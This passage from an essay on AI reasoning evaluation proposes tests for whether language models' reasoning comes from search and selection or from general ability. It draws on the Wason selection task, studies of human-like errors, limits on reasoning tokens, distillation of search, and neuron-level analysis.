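The Wason selection task, a reasoning puzzle, is useful for comparing errors item by item. Four cards show 7, an even number, D and d. The rule is that a card with an odd number on one side has a capital letter on the other. The solver must decide which cards they need to turn over to check the rule.

The answer is 7 and d, because only an odd number paired with a small letter would break the rule. Fewer than 10% of people choose these two cards, and many choose 7 and D instead. People do much better when the rule concerns a duty, such as a nurse having to wear gloves if there is spilled blood. The logic is the same in both cases, so the difference is a content effect.

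Whether selection removes the usual human error depends on the selector. Suppose a model makes the usual error, choosing 7 and D, in 60% of attempts, picks the correct pair in 30% and gives some other answer in 10%. A majority vote over many attempts will almost always return the usual error, while a checker with access to the correct answer will never return it. Researchers should compare single attempts, voted answers and checked answers on each item. If the selection account is right, human-like errors should be common in single attempts and disappear under a good checker. If the general-ability account is right, even single attempts should mostly succeed, and the remaining errors should stay on the same hard items when researchers draw more attempts without a checker.

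The content effect does not require training on selected reasoning. *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (2022) found that language models that predate today's reasoning models also did better on realistic rules, so the effect probably came from their training text.

Newer reasoning models still show the effect but make fewer mistakes. *Evaluation of Deontic Conditional Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Abe, Ozeki and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 160 versions of the task. Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model, was right on 98.8% of the rules about duties and 60% of the arbitrary ones. Gemma-3-27B, an ordinary model, scored 77.5% and 38.8%.

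The two models differed more in their mistakes than in their scores. People tend to pick the cards that a rule mentions, even if the rule says "not". On arbitrary rules, Gemma turned over the card that satisfied the rule's second half, which was unnecessary, 70% of the time when the rule named that card and 2.5% of the time when it didn't. For Qwen, the figures were 17.5% and 32.5%, the reverse of the human pattern. Reasoning training may have removed this error, but the two models also differ in other ways.

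A similar pattern appears in everyday reasoning. In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, Studdiford and Lupyan (2026) gave 142 people and 46 models short scenarios. In one, soup is on a table and someone turns on the stove. Both people and models often fail to choose "colder" as the more likely outcome for the soup. People averaged 71%, while DeepSeek-R1 scored 90% and GPT-5.2 scored 87%. These two models matched people's answers less closely than Gemma-4-12B, which scored 61%.

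Richardson, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Theory-Grounded Evaluation of Human-Like Fallacy Patterns in LLM Reasoning*, seem to find the opposite. They used a psychological theory to generate 383 problems that should lead people into specific fallacies. Among 38 models, those with higher general ratings tended to make a larger share of their mistakes in the predicted way, although the correlation was modest (0.36). Both findings can be true, because a model can make fewer mistakes overall while a larger share of them are human-like. Richardson and colleagues also found no link between a model's rating and its accuracy on these problems.

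Other evidence that people and models find the same items hard is mixed. Arthur found that people scored 49% on items that at least three-quarters of the models got wrong, and 85% on items that at least three-quarters got right. But in *Modeling Understanding of Story-Based Analogies Using Large Language Models* (2025), only one combination of model and prompt reliably matched human difficulty, though the study used just 18 items.

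More sampling does not remove errors that a generator makes consistently. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested models on rough numerical estimates. Different models' average errors on the same questions correlated at 0.83, or about 0.65 when measured with methods that give less weight to extreme values. Only the variation around each question's average was close to random across draws.

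The main confound is the training text, which contains both human mistakes and discussions of famous puzzles. Human-like errors therefore help explain why a system resembles people, but they are weak evidence about whether its reasoning is general.

### One attempt with limited reasoning

ARC-AGI-3 penalises wasted moves but does not limit hidden reasoning. A stricter test would allow only one final answer, ban tools and cap the number of reasoning tokens, and researchers would vary the cap.

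Suppose each idea takes 500 tokens and the system recognises a correct idea when it produces one. A limit of 50,000 tokens allows 100 ideas, and a limit of 2,000 allows four. If each idea has a 2% chance of being right, the chance of success falls from 87% to 8% under the lower limit. If each idea has a 60% chance, it falls from nearly 100% to 97%. The selection account predicts a large drop like the first, and the general-ability account predicts a small one like the second.

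A good reasoner can also fail under a tight limit because a single solution takes more than 2,000 tokens to work out. Researchers should therefore use problems with short solutions and give people a comparable time limit. Low and high reasoning-effort settings are a poor substitute for a fixed limit because they sometimes barely change how much a model writes.

Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026) ran a test close to this one in *Reasoning aligns language models to human cognition*. In each game, one of four buttons shows red 90% of the time and the others 50%. The player presses buttons for 2 to 15 rounds, with up to three unavailable each round, and then makes one final choice. People found the right button about 61% of the time, roughly as often as the best model, GPT-5 mini. The best quarter of players did about seven points better.

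Extended reasoning made models much better at interpreting what they had seen, but only slightly better at choosing which button to press. With little or no reasoning, models hardly benefited from longer games. They may have needed the extra text to compare candidates or just to add up the evidence. Richardson and colleagues tested only one fixed allowance, 2,400 thinking tokens, so their results cannot show how steeply accuracy falls as the allowance shrinks.

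### When a search becomes a single attempt

All five tests measure behaviour. Training on filtered successes, as in STaR, can teach a model to directly produce reasoning that previously took a long search to find. Researchers call this distilling the search into the model.

Kong and colleagues prove that if a model sometimes takes a certain step, and attempts that include the step succeed more often, then the step is more common among successful attempts than among all attempts.

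Suppose a model takes a useful step in 10% of attempts, and attempts succeed half the time with the step and 10% of the time without it. The step then appears in 36% of successful attempts. If the model learns to reproduce those attempts exactly, the share rises to 74% after a second round and 93% after a third. The model now usually takes the step on its first attempt, even though most of the original attempts failed.

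A single visible attempt cannot rule out selection during training, and neither can a strict limit on hidden reasoning. Success on new families of problems makes that explanation less likely, but the developer may have trained the model on thousands of similar families. The developer's records could show how many attempts it generated and discarded.

Researchers who can train a model could also train one copy on its successful attempts and another on an equal number of unfiltered attempts, then give both copies all five tests. Any consistent difference between the copies would come from the selection.

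### Evidence from inside a model

Examining a model's network can show how it reaches an answer. Studdiford and Lupyan changed single words in their scenarios to find which neurons, the network's basic units, responded to specific content and which responded to the problem's abstract structure. They then disturbed each group and measured how closely the model's answers still matched people's.

The models contained both kinds of neuron, but the content-sensitive ones contributed far more to the match with people. Studdiford and Lupyan conclude that everyday reasoning relies heavily on pattern matching in both people and models. The evidence about people is less direct because researchers could not disturb human neurons in the same way. The result also comes from short everyday scenarios, so it does not rule out more abstract reasoning on other tasks.

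The same method could test for an internal assessor. Researchers could look for a signal that appears when a step is wrong, before the model writes anything like "wait". If suppressing the signal made the model need many more attempts to solve a problem, the model was probably using it to assess its reasoning. If the signal also worked on unfamiliar kinds of problem, the assessor would be general. The signal could still be a product of selection during training, since examining a trained network doesn't show how it learned what it does.

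### A rule for interpreting the results

| Test | Selection account predicts | General-ability account predicts | Main confound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap the parts | Results collapse with a weak selector | Results depend mainly on the generator | The judge solves the problem itself |
| Carry-over | The tenth problem takes about as many attempts as the first | The tenth takes far fewer | Reused files, familiar formats or easier problems |
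| New combinations | Single attempts fail much more often than on familiar combinations | Single attempts succeed about as often | Overlap with training data |
| Errors by item | Human-like errors are common until a checker removes them | Errors are few and stay on the same hard items | Human errors and known puzzles in training text |
| One limited attempt | Success falls steeply as the limit tightens | Success falls gradually | Some solutions need long working |

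Tests of carry-over and new combinations should count most, because filtered training can more easily produce good results on the other tests. Researchers should set the thresholds in advance and use problem families created after the model's training.

If a system fails both of these tests and does much worse with a weak selector or a tight limit on reasoning, the evidence favours the selection account. If it fails both but still solves familiar problems in one short attempt, distilled search is the more likely explanation. If it passes both in many unrelated families of problems, without a strong selector and with about as many attempts as people need, the evidence favours the general-ability account, even if selection during training produced the ability. If it passes only in families close to its training data, its ability is real but limited to those areas.
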